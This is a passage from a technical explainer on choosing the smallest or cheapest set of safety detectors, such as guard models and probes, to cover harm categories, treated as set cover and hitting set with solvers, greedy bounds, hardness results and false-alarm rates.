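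Large pools also contain more false 1s. If 16,384 features each have a true recall of 50%, then with ten test examples and a minimum recall of 70%, the 17% chance of a false 1 calculated earlier would produce about 2,800 false 1s per class. With 100 examples the expected number falls to 0.6 per class, but a catalogue with 44 classes could still have dozens in total.

### How a solver proves that no smaller set exists

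For tables too large for these methods, developers can use an integer programming solver. The solver tracks the smallest covering set found so far and a lower bound on the size of any covering set, usually computed by allowing fractional choices of detectors. When the lower bound, rounded up, equals the size of the best set found, no smaller covering set exists. Until then, the solver adds constraints or splits the problem into cases to narrow the gap.

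Take the earlier table with four detectors, which we can call F, G, H and I, and six classes, where a different pair of detectors fires on each class. The relaxation gives a lower bound of 2, but the smallest covering set has three detectors. Adding up the conditions for the three classes on which only F, G and H fire gives

2(x_F + x_G + x_H) ≥ 3.

The sum in brackets is therefore at least 1.5, and because it is a whole number, at least 2. The same is true of any other three detectors. Adding up the conditions for all four groups of three gives

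3(x_F + x_G + x_H + x_I) ≥ 8,

so the total is at least 2.67, which rounds up to 3. Conditions like these are called cutting planes, because they cut away fractional solutions without excluding any real set of detectors.

The solver could also use branch and bound, splitting the problem into one case with F and one without. Without F, the set must include G, H and I to cover the three classes that F flags. With F, the other three classes form the same pattern as the table for P, Q and R, so they need two more detectors, and the total is again three. Branch and bound saves time because the solver abandons a case as soon as its lower bound reaches the size of the best set found so far.

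*An Efficient Branch-and-Bound Solver for Hitting Set* (Bläsius, Friedrich and colleagues, 2021) uses bounds that are quicker to compute than the relaxation. The simplest divides the number of uncovered classes by the most that any one detector catches. In the six-class example this gives 6/4, so at least two detectors are needed. The solver also computes packings, and it includes a detector if it finds that leaving it out would raise the lower bound to the size of the best known set. When none of its rules applies, the solver takes the broadest remaining detector and solves the table once with it and once without it.

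Of 4,256 test tables from fields such as biology and databases, the program solved 4,114 in under a second and left only six unsolved after 24 hours. On three quarters of the tables that weren't random, it was at least ten times as fast as Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. However, 3,952 of the tables came from a single problem, sorting similar proteins into groups, so the high share of easy tables may not carry over to other fields.

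MaxSAT solvers use true-or-false conditions instead of inequalities. They must satisfy every "hard" condition and as many "soft" ones as possible. In *PACE Solver Description*, Bannach, Chudigiewitsch and Wienöbst explain how their program UzL writes hitting set in this form. Each class has a hard condition that the set includes at least one detector that fires on it. Each detector has a soft condition that the set leaves it out, so satisfying the most soft conditions means choosing the fewest detectors.

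*Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to solve such a problem, including core-guided search. The solver first tries leaving out every detector. When this fails, it looks for a core, a group of soft conditions that can't all be true. In the table for P, Q and R, only P and R fire on class 1, so they can't both be left out, and at least one detector is necessary. The solver then allows either P or R, but not both, and still leaves out Q. This fails too, because P alone misses class 3 and R alone misses class 2, so at least two detectors are necessary. The next attempt allows two and succeeds. For this table, a packing could only have shown that at least one detector is necessary.

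### Adding classes only when a set misses them

The solver doesn't need the whole catalogue at the start. With lazy constraint generation, also known as the implicit hitting set approach, it begins with a short list of classes and does the following:

1. Find a smallest set of detectors that covers the classes on the list.
2. Look for a class in the catalogue that this set misses.
3. If there is none, stop. Otherwise, add the class to the list and return to step 1.

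Any set that covers the whole catalogue also covers the classes on the list, so it has at least as many detectors as the set from step 1. If the set from step 1 covers the whole catalogue, it is therefore a smallest covering set. The list gets longer in every round and the catalogue is finite, so the process has to end.

In the six-class example, suppose the list starts with weapons instructions and the solver picks C. C misses self-harm, so we add self-harm to the list, and the solver picks A, which covers both classes. A misses fraud, so we add fraud. No detector fires on both self-harm and fraud, so the next set has two members. If it is {A, B}, it covers all six classes, and the three on the list were enough to prove that two detectors is the minimum. If it is {A, D}, we add hate speech, and then {A, B} is the only pair that covers the list.

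The same procedure can reduce the number of measurements. A developer needs a complete row only for each class on the list, and can test the other classes against just the detectors in the current set. With 400 classes and 200 detectors, the full table has 80,000 entries. If the process ends after 20 rounds with 20 classes on the list and never more than five detectors in a set, it needs at most 44,000 entries. It will usually need far fewer, because successive sets share detectors and testing can stop at the first missed class. The saving matters most for guard models, which are slow to run. The procedure can also handle a catalogue too long to write out, such as one defined by combinations of 30 features, if the developer has a program that can search for a missed combination.

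Step 1 is still an NP-hard problem, and the solver has to repeat it with a longer list each time. Rollon, Larrosa and Petrova (2025), in *Anytime Cooperative Implicit Hitting Set Solving*, identify this as a bottleneck. They run a second process alongside the first that accepts any set better than the best known solution, even if it isn't the smallest for the current list. The second process is quicker and improves the upper bound, while the first improves the lower bound, and the two share what they find. On one satellite scheduling problem, the two processes had narrowed the minimum cost to between 350,507 and 355,537 when they reached the 30-minute time limit. A developer who stops a search early therefore still knows how much smaller the best set could be.

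Solvers sometimes make mistakes. Ihalainen and colleagues compared several of them for step 1 on 1,786 optimisation problems, allowing an hour for each. Gurobi solved the most, 951, but on four problems it reported a solution as optimal when it wasn't. They attribute such errors to rounding in its arithmetic. SCIP, another solver, has a mode meant to avoid rounding errors, but it solved only 762 problems and also gave four wrong results.

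They found the errors using a version of the solver that writes a proof for a separate program to check. Writing the proof typically added about 11% to the running time, and checking it took nearly six times as long as solving the problem. For a firing table that takes seconds to solve, a developer can easily spare the extra time.

### Which tables were hard in the PACE 2025 contest?

The PACE contest compares solvers on tables that the solvers' developers haven't seen. In the exact hitting set track in 2025, programs from seven teams were each given 100 such tables, with 30 minutes per table, one processor core and 16 gigabytes of memory. A table counted as solved only if the program found a smallest set. According to Grobler and Siebertz, a program called UzL and one from TU Wien each solved 79 tables, and UzL won because it took less time. The third-place program solved 78.

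Of the 100 instances, 85 were solved by at least one program. The other 15 were all based on Watts–Strogatz random graphs, which are made by placing vertices in a ring, joining each to its nearest neighbours, and redirecting some edges at random. Even fairly small graphs of this kind were too hard for most programs. Many programs quickly solved large instances based on road networks, and many social networks were easy despite their size because their smallest sets had very few members.

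The five-vertex ring suggests why the Watts–Strogatz graphs were so hard, which Grobler and Siebertz don't explain. Vertices in a ring all have the same number of neighbours, so no detector is much broader than the rest. The reduction rules can therefore delete little, and many sets look about equally good. Random edges then break up the regular pattern that would otherwise make a ring easy to solve.

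Bannach and colleagues report that UzL's reduction rules, which shrink the table, took a fraction of a second and made many instances faster to solve, but didn't increase the number solved within 30 minutes. Using more than one solver would have helped more, because each of the top two failed on six instances that some other program solved.

### Choosing words that separate human from AI text

In *Optimization Techniques for Solving the Minimum Red-Blue Separating Set Problem* (2026), Djukanović, Vujičić Stanković and colleagues tested exact methods on a problem closer to choosing detectors. Using answers from people and ChatGPT to the same questions, they looked for the fewest words whose presence or absence distinguishes every human answer in the sample from every ChatGPT answer. Each pair of one human and one ChatGPT answer corresponds to a class, and each word corresponds to a detector.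 A word flags a pair if it appears in exactly one of the two answers.

The 42 tables come from samples of 100 to 250 questions. In 32 of them, a word counts as present if it appears at least once. In the other ten, it has to appear at least two or three times, which leaves fewer candidate words. The largest table has about 70,000 pairs and 3,600 words. Its pool is about as large as the pool of 3,520 probes, and it has far more rows than any published catalogue has classes.

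Their most successful method was a form of lazy constraint generation. Instead of starting a new search in each round, it keeps a single branch-and-bound search going and adds missed pairs along the way. With an hour per table, not counting preparation that took up to nearly two hours, it proved a smallest set for 16 of the 42. A standard integer program that included every pair from the start managed 11. The table below compares the lazy method with UzL, which had up to two hours:

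| | At least one appearance | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tables | 32 | 5 | 5 |
| Candidate words | 1,622–3,621 | 477–1,141 | 222–541 |
| Average number of words that separate a pair | 94–121 | 30–36 | 16–19 |
| Solved by the lazy method | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Solved by UzL | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The easy tables had pairs that few words could separate. In six of the ten stricter tables, some pair had only one such word, so any solution had to include it. Deleting redundant pairs removed 13% to 94% of the rows. In the other 32 tables, at least three words separated every pair, so no word was forced, and the same rule removed at most 0.7% of the rows. The lazy method worked better because it added only 3.5% to 17.6% of the remaining pairs.

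Weak lower bounds probably contributed too. The broadest words, such as "or", "as" and "with", appear in about half of the answers and separate about half of the pairs. Dividing the number of pairs by the number that the broadest word separates therefore gives a lower bound of only about two words, while the smallest sets found for these tables had at least ten. After an hour, there was often still a gap between the lower bound and the size of the best set found. For the samples of 200 questions, the lazy method's best sets had 14.3 words on average, and its lower bounds averaged 11.1.

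Much smaller tables can be hard to solve too. Djukanović and colleagues also ran their methods on random graphs, where each vertex is both a thing to separate and a candidate. On graphs with 100 vertices and a fifth of all possible edges, the best lower bounds after an hour averaged 9, while the best sets had 10 members. So a problem with only 100 detectors isn't necessarily easy. But a random graph has no structure for a solver to exploit, unlike the POLY-GUARD table with its few broad models.

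Finally, they tested how many words in the smallest sets could be replaced. Given two hours per table, the lazy method solved 19 tables, and the sets it found contained 272 words in total. They then banned each word in turn and solved the table again. For 113 words, no set of the same size worked without the banned word. These words are mandatory, meaning that they belong to every smallest set for their table. Another 151 were replaceable, and eight remained undecided. Two tables had only one smallest set, with ten words in one case and 18 in the other. In four tables, every word in the set found was replaceable.

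Mandatory and replaceable words separated about the same number of pairs on average, so this number didn't show whether a word was mandatory. In one table, the word "error" separated only 4% of the pairs, but every smallest set included it.

A developer can run the same test on a covering set. In the six-class example, banning A or B raises the minimum from two detectors to three, so both are mandatory even though neither is forced. The test also shows how many more detectors the developer would need if they dropped one that is expensive to run.

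## How close to the smallest set does a fast method come?

A developer who can't wait for an exact search can use the greedy method, which repeatedly adds the detector that fires on the most classes still uncovered. It reads the table at most once for each detector it adds, so it is fast even on large tables. With 400 classes, its set is never more than 6.6 times as large as the smallest. For large catalogues, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a much better factor unless P = NP, but the greedy set is usually far smaller than this bound allows.

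### Greedy on tables we have already solved

In the six-class example, the greedy method picks C first because it flags four classes, more than any other detector. That leaves self-harm, which A and E flag, and fraud, which B and D flag. No detector flags both, so the greedy method needs two more and ends with three, although the two detectors in {A, B} flag all six classes.

Dropping redundant detectors afterwards sometimes gives the smallest set. If greedy adds A and B after C, the developer can then drop C, leaving the smallest set, {A, B}. The other possible results, {A, C, D}, {B, C, E} and {C, D, E}, have no redundant detectors to drop. If greedy breaks ties at random, trimming has a one in four chance of producing the smallest set.

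On the POLY-GUARD table, the greedy method finds a smallest set at all eight minimums from 50% to 90%. The broadest model belongs to a smallest set at each one, unlike the broadest detector in the six-class example. For the 35 law categories, the greedy method picks LlamaGuard 2 and then two more models, and three is the fewest possible.

### Proving a limit on greedy's error

Chekuri (2018) proves the guarantee in the lecture notes *Covering Problems* by dividing the size of the greedy set among the classes. Each time the greedy method adds a detector, we divide a charge of 1 equally among the classes that detector newly covers. In the example, the four classes that C covers get a charge of ¼ each, and self-harm and fraud get 1 each. The charges add up to 3, the number of detectors in the greedy set.

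Now take any detector in the pool, and suppose it fires on t classes. We list those classes in the order in which greedy covers them. Just before greedy covers the first, all t are uncovered. Greedy could have taken this detector and covered t new classes, so whatever it takes instead covers at least t, and the first class gets a charge of at most 1/t. Just before greedy covers the second, at least t − 1 are uncovered, so its charge is at most 1/(t − 1). The last class gets at most 1. Together, the detector's classes have a charge of at most

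H(t) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t.

Let k be the size of the smallest covering set and s the most classes that any detector catches. Each of the k detectors accounts for a charge of at most H(s), and together they catch every class, so

size of the greedy set ≤ H(s) · k.

H(s) grows slowly, staying between ln s and ln s + 1. It is about 3.1 for s = 12, 4.4 for s = 45 and 6.6 for s = 400.

The charges from a run also give a lower bound for the particular table. In the example, the largest total charge on any detector's classes is 1.5, which both A and B reach. Dividing every charge by 1.5 gives class weights that meet the conditions of the relaxation's dual. These weights total 3/1.5 = 2, so every covering set has at least two detectors. Singla calls this kind of argument dual fitting. A developer can do the same calculation after any greedy run to get a limit on the error that is at least as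 good as H(s).

A different count gives a tighter limit when the smallest set is large relative to the catalogue. If the smallest set has k detectors, at every step one of them catches at least 1/k of the classes still uncovered, so greedy's next pick covers at least that share. With n classes, at most k are left after k · ln(n/k) steps, rounded up, and greedy needs at most k more detectors for those. If the smallest set for 44 classes has ten detectors, greedy needs at most 25, whereas the H(44) factor would allow 43. *Near-Logarithmic Inapproximability of Parameterized Set Cover* (Lin and Zheng, 2026) gives greedy's worst-case factor for large n as ln n − ln ln n, to within a bounded amount.

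Greedy can do much better than its guarantee on a typical table. In the earlier table with 400 classes and 200 detectors, filled in by coin tosses, the smallest set very probably has five detectors. The broadest detector catches about 227 classes, which leaves 173. By a rough calculation, the next three choices leave about 68, then 23, then 5, and some remaining detector very probably catches all five. Greedy therefore usually needs five or six detectors, while the guarantee allows about 30.

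### Tables that mislead greedy

Chekuri gives a family of tables where two detectors are enough to flag every class but greedy takes many. In the version with 14 classes, R₁ fires on one half of the classes and R₂ on the other, seven each. C₃ fires on eight classes, C₂ on four others and C₁ on the last two, each split evenly between the halves. Greedy takes C₃ first because eight is more than seven. R₁ and R₂ would then add only three classes each, so greedy takes C₂, which adds four. After that they would add only one each, so greedy takes C₁, which adds two. Extending the table by one more detector of this kind roughly doubles the number of classes. With 510 classes, greedy takes eight detectors, which is four times the minimum and below the guaranteed limit of 6.1 times.

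A second family comes closer to the limit, even though only two detectors fire on each class. Take twelve detectors that together will cover everything. Then, for each number i from 1 to 12, add as many detectors as 12/i allows, rounded down. Each of these shares one class with each of i different detectors from the original twelve, and two detectors with the same i never share classes with the same one. This gives 127 classes and 35 added detectors. If ties go the wrong way, greedy starts with the added detector that fires on twelve classes, continues with the one that fires on eleven, and ends up taking all 35. The guarantee allows 37. (Chekuri notes that a small change to the tables makes greedy fail without unlucky ties.)

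Applying the three rules for shrinking a table before running greedy gives the smallest set in both families. In the second, each added detector with i = 1 fires on a single class, which one of the original twelve also catches. Deleting these added detectors forces the choice of all twelve originals, which form the smallest set. In the first family, many classes have exactly the same detectors. Deleting the duplicates reduces the 14 classes to six. R₁ and R₂ catch three each and every other detector catches two, so greedy takes R₁ and R₂. It therefore makes sense to apply the rules first, though on some other tables they delete nothing.

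### Rounding the relaxation

Greedy's guarantee gets weaker as detectors flag more classes. The relaxation, which allows fractional choices, gives a guarantee that depends instead on how many detectors fire on each class. Let f be the largest number of detectors that fire on any one class. We solve the relaxation and keep every detector with a value of at least 1/f.

The detectors we keep cover every class. At most f detectors fire on each class, and their values add up to at least 1, so at least one of them has a value of 1/f or more and is kept. Each detector we keep contributes at least 1/f to the relaxation's total, so the number we keep is at most f times that total. Because the total is no larger than the size of the smallest covering set, we keep at most f times as many detectors as that set contains.

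In the six-class example, the relaxation has only one best solution, with a value of 1 for A and B and 0 for the other detectors. Rounding therefore gives {A, B}, while the greedy method gave three detectors. On the five-vertex ring, every detector has a value of ½, so rounding keeps all five, although three are enough. Dropping redundant detectors one at a time, in any order, then leaves three.

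If at most three detectors fire on each of 400 classes, rounding guarantees a set no more than 3 times the smallest possible size, while the guaranteed factor for greedy can be as high as 6.6. If at most two detectors fire on each class (f = 2), the earlier hardness result for vertex cover implies that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed factor below 2 unless P = NP.

Chekuri also describes a randomized version that doesn't depend on f. In each round, we include each detector with a probability equal to its value in the relaxation. The chance that a round misses a given class is at most 1/e, or about 37%. With 400 classes, the chance that twelve rounds leave any class uncovered is at most 0.25%. The expected number of detectors is at most twelve times the relaxation's minimum, which is a weaker guarantee than greedy's. But the developer can repeat the procedure and keep the smallest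 covering set it finds.

### Why the factor is logarithmic

To show that no fast method can always come within a factor c of the smallest set, theorists convert a hard problem into tables of detectors and classes. If the answer to the hard problem is yes, k detectors cover every class. If it is no, every covering set has more than c · k detectors. A fast method that always came within a factor c would distinguish the two cases and so solve the hard problem.

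Lin and Zheng trace how these results approached the greedy method's factor. In 1994, Carsten Lund and Mihalis Yannakakis ruled out a factor of 0.36 ln n for n classes. Uriel Feige raised this to (1 − ε) ln n in 1998, for any fixed ε above 0. Both proofs assumed more than P ≠ NP, and Feige's assumed that some problem in NP takes longer than n^O(log log n) steps. Ran Raz and Shmuel Safra, and separately Sanjeev Arora and Madhu Sudan, proved NP-hardness for smaller multiples of ln n. In 2014, Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved the theorem needed to complete a reduction by Dana Moshkovitz, which showed that guaranteeing a factor of (1 − ε) ln n is NP-hard. This matches the greedy method's factor except for terms that grow more slowly than ln n.

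The logarithm comes from blocks of classes that Feige built into his tables. He divided each block into k parts in many random ways. The k parts of a single division cover the block. Parts from different divisions overlap at random, so each one covers only about 1/k of what is left, and covering the block takes about k · ln n of them. If the answer is yes, detectors can be chosen so that their parts in each block come from a single division, but if the answer is no, this can't be done in every block.

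These theorems apply to catalogues that grow without limit. With 400 classes, a developer can improve on the factor of 6.6 by combining greedy with an exact method, as Lin and Zheng do in one of their arguments. After choosing 3k detectors, greedy leaves at most 19 classes uncovered, because e⁻³ · 400 is just under 20. Dynamic programming can then cover the remaining classes with the fewest possible detectors, at most k, for a total of at most 4k. With a pool of 200 detectors, the dynamic programming takes about 100 million steps and runs in less than a second.

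### Can more time help when the smallest set is small?

The NP-hardness results apply to methods that run in polynomial time however large the smallest set is. If its size, k, is small, we might accept a running time of f(k) · nᶜ, where n is now the number of detectors. The problem is W[2]-complete, so finding the smallest set in that time is probably impossible, but coming within a factor of two or three might have been easier.

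Guruswami and Ren (2026), in *Almost Optimal FPT Inapproximability for k-SetCover*, a paper from September 2026, show that it isn't. If FPT ≠ W[1], no method with such a running time can guarantee a factor of log n / log log n. GPT-6 Astra found the proof. It starts from the search for a clique in a graph, and we can follow it for a clique of three vertices, a triangle. (Triangles are easy to find, but the same steps work for larger cliques.)

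1. Make one detector for each edge of the graph.
2. Choose a number h of at least 3. Make a collection of labellings, each of which gives every vertex a label from 1 to 2h, such that for any 2h vertices, some labelling gives them all different labels.
3. List all graphs on the points 1 to 2h that have at most h edges and no triangle.
4. Make one class for each pair of a labelling and a listed graph. A detector fires on the class if the two ends of its edge get the same label, or if the listed graph has no edge between their labels.

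If the original graph has a triangle, the detectors for its three edges cover every class. For any class, if two corners of the triangle get the same label, the detector for the edge between them fires. Otherwise the corners have three different labels. The listed graph has no triangle, so it lacks an edge between two of these labels, and the detector for the edge between the corners with those labels fires.

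Now suppose the original graph has no triangle, and take any h detectors. Their edges touch at most 2h vertices, so some labelling gives each of these vertices a different label. Copying the h edges onto the labels gives a graph with at most h edges and no triangle. This graph is on the list, so it and the labelling form a class on which none of the h detectors fires. A covering set therefore needs more than h detectors.

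For a clique of q vertices, the gap is between q(q − 1)/2 detectors and more than h detectors. The number of listed graphs grows quickly with h, but the table stays polynomial in size as long as h is at most about log n / log log n. The factor comes from this limit on h.

Lin and Zheng independently proved a similar result, also under FPT ≠ W[1], that takes the number of classes into account as well. If the number of classes is only a power of log n, greedy is already within a factor of O(log log n) of the smallest set, so a pool of thousands of detectors with 44 classes is not a hard case.

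Stronger lower bounds on the running time used to depend on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), so they lost their basis when OpenAI refuted it. Lin and Zheng replace it with the k-OV hypothesis. Applied to detectors, this hypothesis concerns k pools of n detectors each and a catalogue of classes whose length is a multiple of log n. It is that deciding whether some choice of one detector from each pool covers every class takes about as long as trying all nᵏ combinations.

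| Assumption | Factor ruled out | Running time | State of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPT ≠ W[1] | log n / log log n (Guruswami and Ren) | f(k) · nᶜ | unproved |
| ETH | (log n / log log n)^(1/k) (Lin, 2019) | f(k) · n^o(k) | false |
| ETH | log n / log log n (Guruswami and Ren) | f(k) · n^o(k/log k) | false |
| k-OV | a constant times log n / (k² log log n) (Lin and Zheng) | f(k) · n^(εk) for some fixed ε | unproved |

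### A fixed number of detectors

Some developers can run only k detectors and want to catch as many classes as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, and the greedy method stops after k steps. It always catches at least 63% as many classes as the best k detectors would.

To see why, let M be the number of classes that the best k detectors catch. If greedy has caught fewer than M so far, at least one of those k detectors would add 1/k of the shortfall or more. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the shortfall, and after k steps greedy has caught at least

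(1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ) · M.

The guaranteed share is 75% for two detectors, 70% for three and 67% for five, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as k grows. In the six-class example, the best pair of detectors catches all six classes. Greedy picks C and one other detector and catches five, the minimum guaranteed, since 75% of six is 4.5 and the number of classes must be whole. Feige proved that guaranteeing any fixed share above 1 − 1/e for all k is NP-hard.

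The argument relies only on diminishing returns, meaning that a detector never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. Chekuri's notes treat this general case, called submodularity. A developer can therefore run greedy on individual test examples instead of the firing table. Suppose each class has 100 unsafe examples and the minimum recall is 80%. To score a set of detectors, we count the examples it catches in each class, cap each count at 80, and add the capped counts. This score has diminishing returns, and it reaches its maximum exactly when the set catches at least 80 examples of every class.

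Greedy can then choose two detectors that reach the minimum recall on a class only when combined, a choice the firing table would have ruled out. Laurence Wolsey proved in 1982 that the greedy set is at most 1 + ln(v) times the size of the smallest set, where v is the highest score of any single detector. With twelve classes, v is at most 960 and the factor is at most 7.9. This guarantee is weaker than the factor of 3.1, but the smallest set may also be smaller here.

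A developer might instead fix a target, such as 90% of the classes, and look for the fewest detectors that reach it. *Fixed Budget vs. Covering Target* (Kundu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) shows that this version can be much harder to approximate than the fixed-budget version when the table has a low VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of classes for which every possible combination of 0s and 1s appears in some detector's column. A pool of 19 detectors has a VC dimension of at most 4, because five classes have 32 combinations and each detector supplies only one.

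For tables with a bounded VC dimension d, a method by Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru, Robert Kleinberg and Hooyeon Lee gets within any chosen fraction ε of the best coverage possible on a fixed budget. For the target version, no method that runs in f(k) · nᶜ time can guarantee a factor below 2, even when the VC dimension is seven, unless FPT = W[1].

Neither result matters much in practice for a small pool. The running time of the fixed-budget method has an exponent of about kd/ε, ignoring logarithms. For k = 5 detectors, a VC dimension of d = 4 and an error of ε = 10%, the exponent is about 200, so trying every set of five is far quicker.

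### How well do heuristics do in practice?

The PACE 2025 contest had a heuristic track for hitting set, in which programs had five minutes per table to find as small a set as they could, without having to prove anything about it. Grobler and Siebertz chose larger tables for this track than for the exact one. A program's score on a table was

((u − k)/(u − k*))²,

where k is the size of its set, k* is the size of the best known set, and u is 2k* or the number of elements, whichever is smaller. If u is 2k*, a set 1% larger than the best known scores about 0.98.

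The winning program, from a team at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, scored 99.79 out of 100 over 100 tables, which corresponds to sets about 0.1% larger than the best known. The runner-up scored 99.73, and the sixth of the eight programs scored 95.73, which corresponds to sets about 2% larger. These figures may understate the error, because the best known set may not be the smallest. But the greedy method's guarantee allows much larger errors, with sets three to seven times the smallest size.

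The leading programs use greedy only as a starting point. *Weighting-Based Local Search Heuristic for the Hitting Set Problem* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning program, which first applies the three rules for shrinking the table. It then runs a version of greedy that gives more weight to classes few detectors catch, counting each uncovered class as 1 divided by the number of detectors that fire on it. In the six-class example, this still picks C first, with a total of 5/3 against 4/3 each for A and B.

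The local search that follows can repair such a mistake. It removes a detector, then searches for a way to cover every class with the smaller set by swapping detectors in and out. Suppose greedy returned {C, D, E} and the program removes D, which leaves fraud uncovered. Replacing E with B covers fraud but leaves self-harm uncovered. Replacing C with A then covers every class, giving {A, B}. When no swap helps, the program raises the weight of an uncovered class so that later swaps favour covering it.

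The runner-up quickly estimates the solution's size to choose between several versions of greedy, then improves the result by local search. In *Reductions and Heuristic Search for the Dominating Set Problem and the Hitting Set Problem*, Fontan and Verger (2025) report that the usual version works well when the solution contains a small share of the pool, while starting with every detector and dropping redundant ones works well when it contains most of the pool.

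Entries for the contest's other problem, dominating set, show a similar pattern. Dominating set is the special case of set cover in which each vertex of a graph covers itself and its neighbours. *PACE Solver Description: twin_width_fmi* (2025) reports that simulated annealing, a form of random local search, did better than plain greedy on the contest's tables, and that another of the team's heuristics did better still. *Distribution-Aware Programming* (2026) tested a computer-generated solver built from examples of the contest's graphs. Its sets were about 3.3% larger than those of the strongest entries that gave a valid answer on every graph.

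## What do false alarms and running costs change?

A detector that flags every text has 100% recall on every class. It gets a 1 in every row of the firing table, so it is a smallest covering set on its own, and every exact method described so far could return it. It would also make the service useless by flagging every harmless text. The firing table has no rows for harmless texts and doesn't record what each detector costs to run. Adding either can change which set is best, and accounting for false alarms also makes it much harder for a fast method to guarantee a good answer.

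### How false alarms add up

Five detectors with a false alarm rate of 1% each have a combined rate between 1% and 5%. If their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Real detectors probably have a somewhat lower combined rate, because a harmless text about a dangerous subject tends to set off several at once.

A developer who can accept a combined false alarm rate of 1% can guarantee it by holding each of the five detectors to 0.2%. Doing so requires raising their thresholds, which lowers their recall and may turn some 1s in the firing table into 0s. If the developer then needs a sixth detector to cover a class the five now miss, the limit for each falls to about 0.17%, and more 1s may become 0s. So with a fixed limit on false alarms, the table depends on how many detectors the developer chooses.

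### A forced detector that flags almost everything

LlamaGuard 2 was the only model in the POLY-GUARD table to reach the minimum recall of 75% on law, so any set of detectors that covers every class at that minimum must include it.

The main results of Kang and colleagues give recall and F1 but no false alarm rates. We can work these out, because the benchmark has about as many harmless texts as unsafe ones. F1 can also be written as twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the number of unsafe texts. With equal numbers of both kinds, recall R and false alarm rate f, this gives

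F1 = 2R/(R + f + 1), so f = 2R/F1 − R − 1.

LlamaGuard 2 has a recall of 86.6% and an F1 of 62.2% on law, so its false alarm rate is

2 · 0.866/0.622 − 0.866 − 1 ≈ 0.92.

For Granite Guardian 3B, with a recall of 74.3% and an F1 of 80.2%, the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of 11%. The paper's appendix lists measured rates for each of the seven law sources, and their averages, 91.7% and 10.6%, are close to the calculated ones. The calculation can fail where a published F1 is an average over categories. On the human resources requests based on Microsoft's rules, it gives LlamaGuard 2 a false alarm rate of 7.8%, but the measured rate is 0.8%.

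LlamaGuard 2 therefore flags harmless law requests slightly more often than unsafe ones, so a flag from it is no evidence that a law request is unsafe, and its 1 in the law row is worthless. The developer would add it because Granite Guardian 3B misses the minimum by 0.7 points, and adding it would raise the false alarm rate on harmless law requests from 11% to at least 92%.

The number of detectors gives no warning of this. At a minimum of 55%, there were five smallest covering sets, each pairing Aegis Defensive with one other model. Aegis Defensive flags only 1.2% of the harmless law requests, so the other model makes most of the difference:

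| Model paired with Aegis Defensive | Its recall on law | Its false alarm rate on law |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 55.7% | 0.1% |
| WildGuard | 63.8% | 2.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 74.3% | 10.6% |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 86.6% | 91.7% |

A larger set of detectors can have fewer false alarms than a smaller one. The requests based on guidance from the State Bar of California fall into six categories. At a minimum recall of 60%, LlamaGuard 2 is the only model that covers all six alone, but it flags 93% of the harmless requests. Granite Guardian 3B and LlamaGuard 3 1B together cover all six. Their false alarm rates are 11% and 47%, so the pair flags at most 58% of the harmless requests.

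Neither choice is good. LlamaGuard 3 1B is in the pair because it flagged three of the five unsafe requests in one category. But it flags about half of all law requests, harmless or not, so flagging at random would do about as well. A simple remedy is to give a detector a 1 only if its false alarm rate on harmless texts of the same kind also stays below a set maximum. With a maximum of 15%, both LlamaGuard models lose their 1s in that category. The row then contains only zeros, so the developer can see that no model in the pool can handle that category.

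These rates are much higher than a service would see overall, because the benchmark's harmless texts cover the same subjects as the unsafe ones. If requests like these made up 1% of a service's harmless traffic, they would add about 0.9 percentage points to LlamaGuard 2's overall rate. The mix of traffic can also change which detector is better. WildGuard flags about 1% of harmless law conversations, while Aegis Defensive flags 57%. But WildGuard flags 88% of harmless conversations about GDPR, the EU's privacy law, while Aegis Defensive flags 50%.

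### Detectors with different costs

Running costs are easier to deal with. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of models that screen web requests for attacks, estimates that checking every request to a service that receives ten million a day would cost about $93,000 a year with one model, Jev, and $614,000 with another, Clef. For a developer choosing between such detectors, the total cost matters more than the number of detectors.

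In weighted set cover, each detector j has a cost cⱼ, and the goal is to find the covering set with the lowest total cost. In the integer program, we only replace the sum of the variables xⱼ with the sum of cⱼxⱼ. We can still swap rows and columns as before, so this is also weighted hitting set, as *Paying for Fractional Error* (2026) notes for the same problem on networks.

Suppose that in the six-class example A and B are guard models that cost 10 each, and C, D and E are probes that cost 1 each. The smallest covering set, {A, B}, costs 20, while {C, D, E} costs 3. The other two irreducible covering sets, {A, C, D} and {B, C, E}, cost 12 each. The cheapest set, {C, D, E}, is the one an unlucky order of deletions produced earlier, when the aim was to use few detectors.

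The greedy method now picks the detector with the lowest cost per newly covered class. In this example, it picks C first, at a cost of ¼ per class, then D to cover fraud and E to cover self-harm. These three detectors form the set with the lowest total cost.

The greedy algorithm's guarantee still holds when detectors have different costs, because the earlier proof works if we divide each detector's cost among the classes it newly covers, instead of dividing a charge of 1. The classes that a detector of cost c catches then get a total charge of at most c · H(s), where s is the most classes that any detector catches and H(s) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/s as before. So the total cost of the greedy algorithm's detectors is at most H(s) times the minimum.

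A developer could use false alarm rates as the costs. A set's total cost is then the sum of its detectors' rates, which equals the set's combined false alarm rate only if no two detectors flag the same harmless text. Otherwise the sum is too high, but for a set of k detectors it is at most k times the combined rate, because the combined rate is at least as high as the average of the individual rates. So if the set with the fewest false alarms has k detectors, the set with the lowest sum has at most k times as many false alarms. This may be good enough for sets of two or three detectors, as in most of the POLY-GUARD examples.

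### Red-blue set cover

To count overlapping false alarms exactly, we need rows for harmless texts as well. In red-blue set cover, which Robert Carr and co-authors introduced in 2000, each element is either red or blue. The task is to choose sets that together contain every blue element and as few red elements as possible, and the number of sets no longer matters. Here the sets are detectors and the blue elements are the unsafe classes. The red elements can be kinds of harmless text or, for an exact count, the individual harmless texts in a test collection.

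Suppose the detectors in the six-class example flag these kinds of harmless text:

| Harmless kind | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry homework | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
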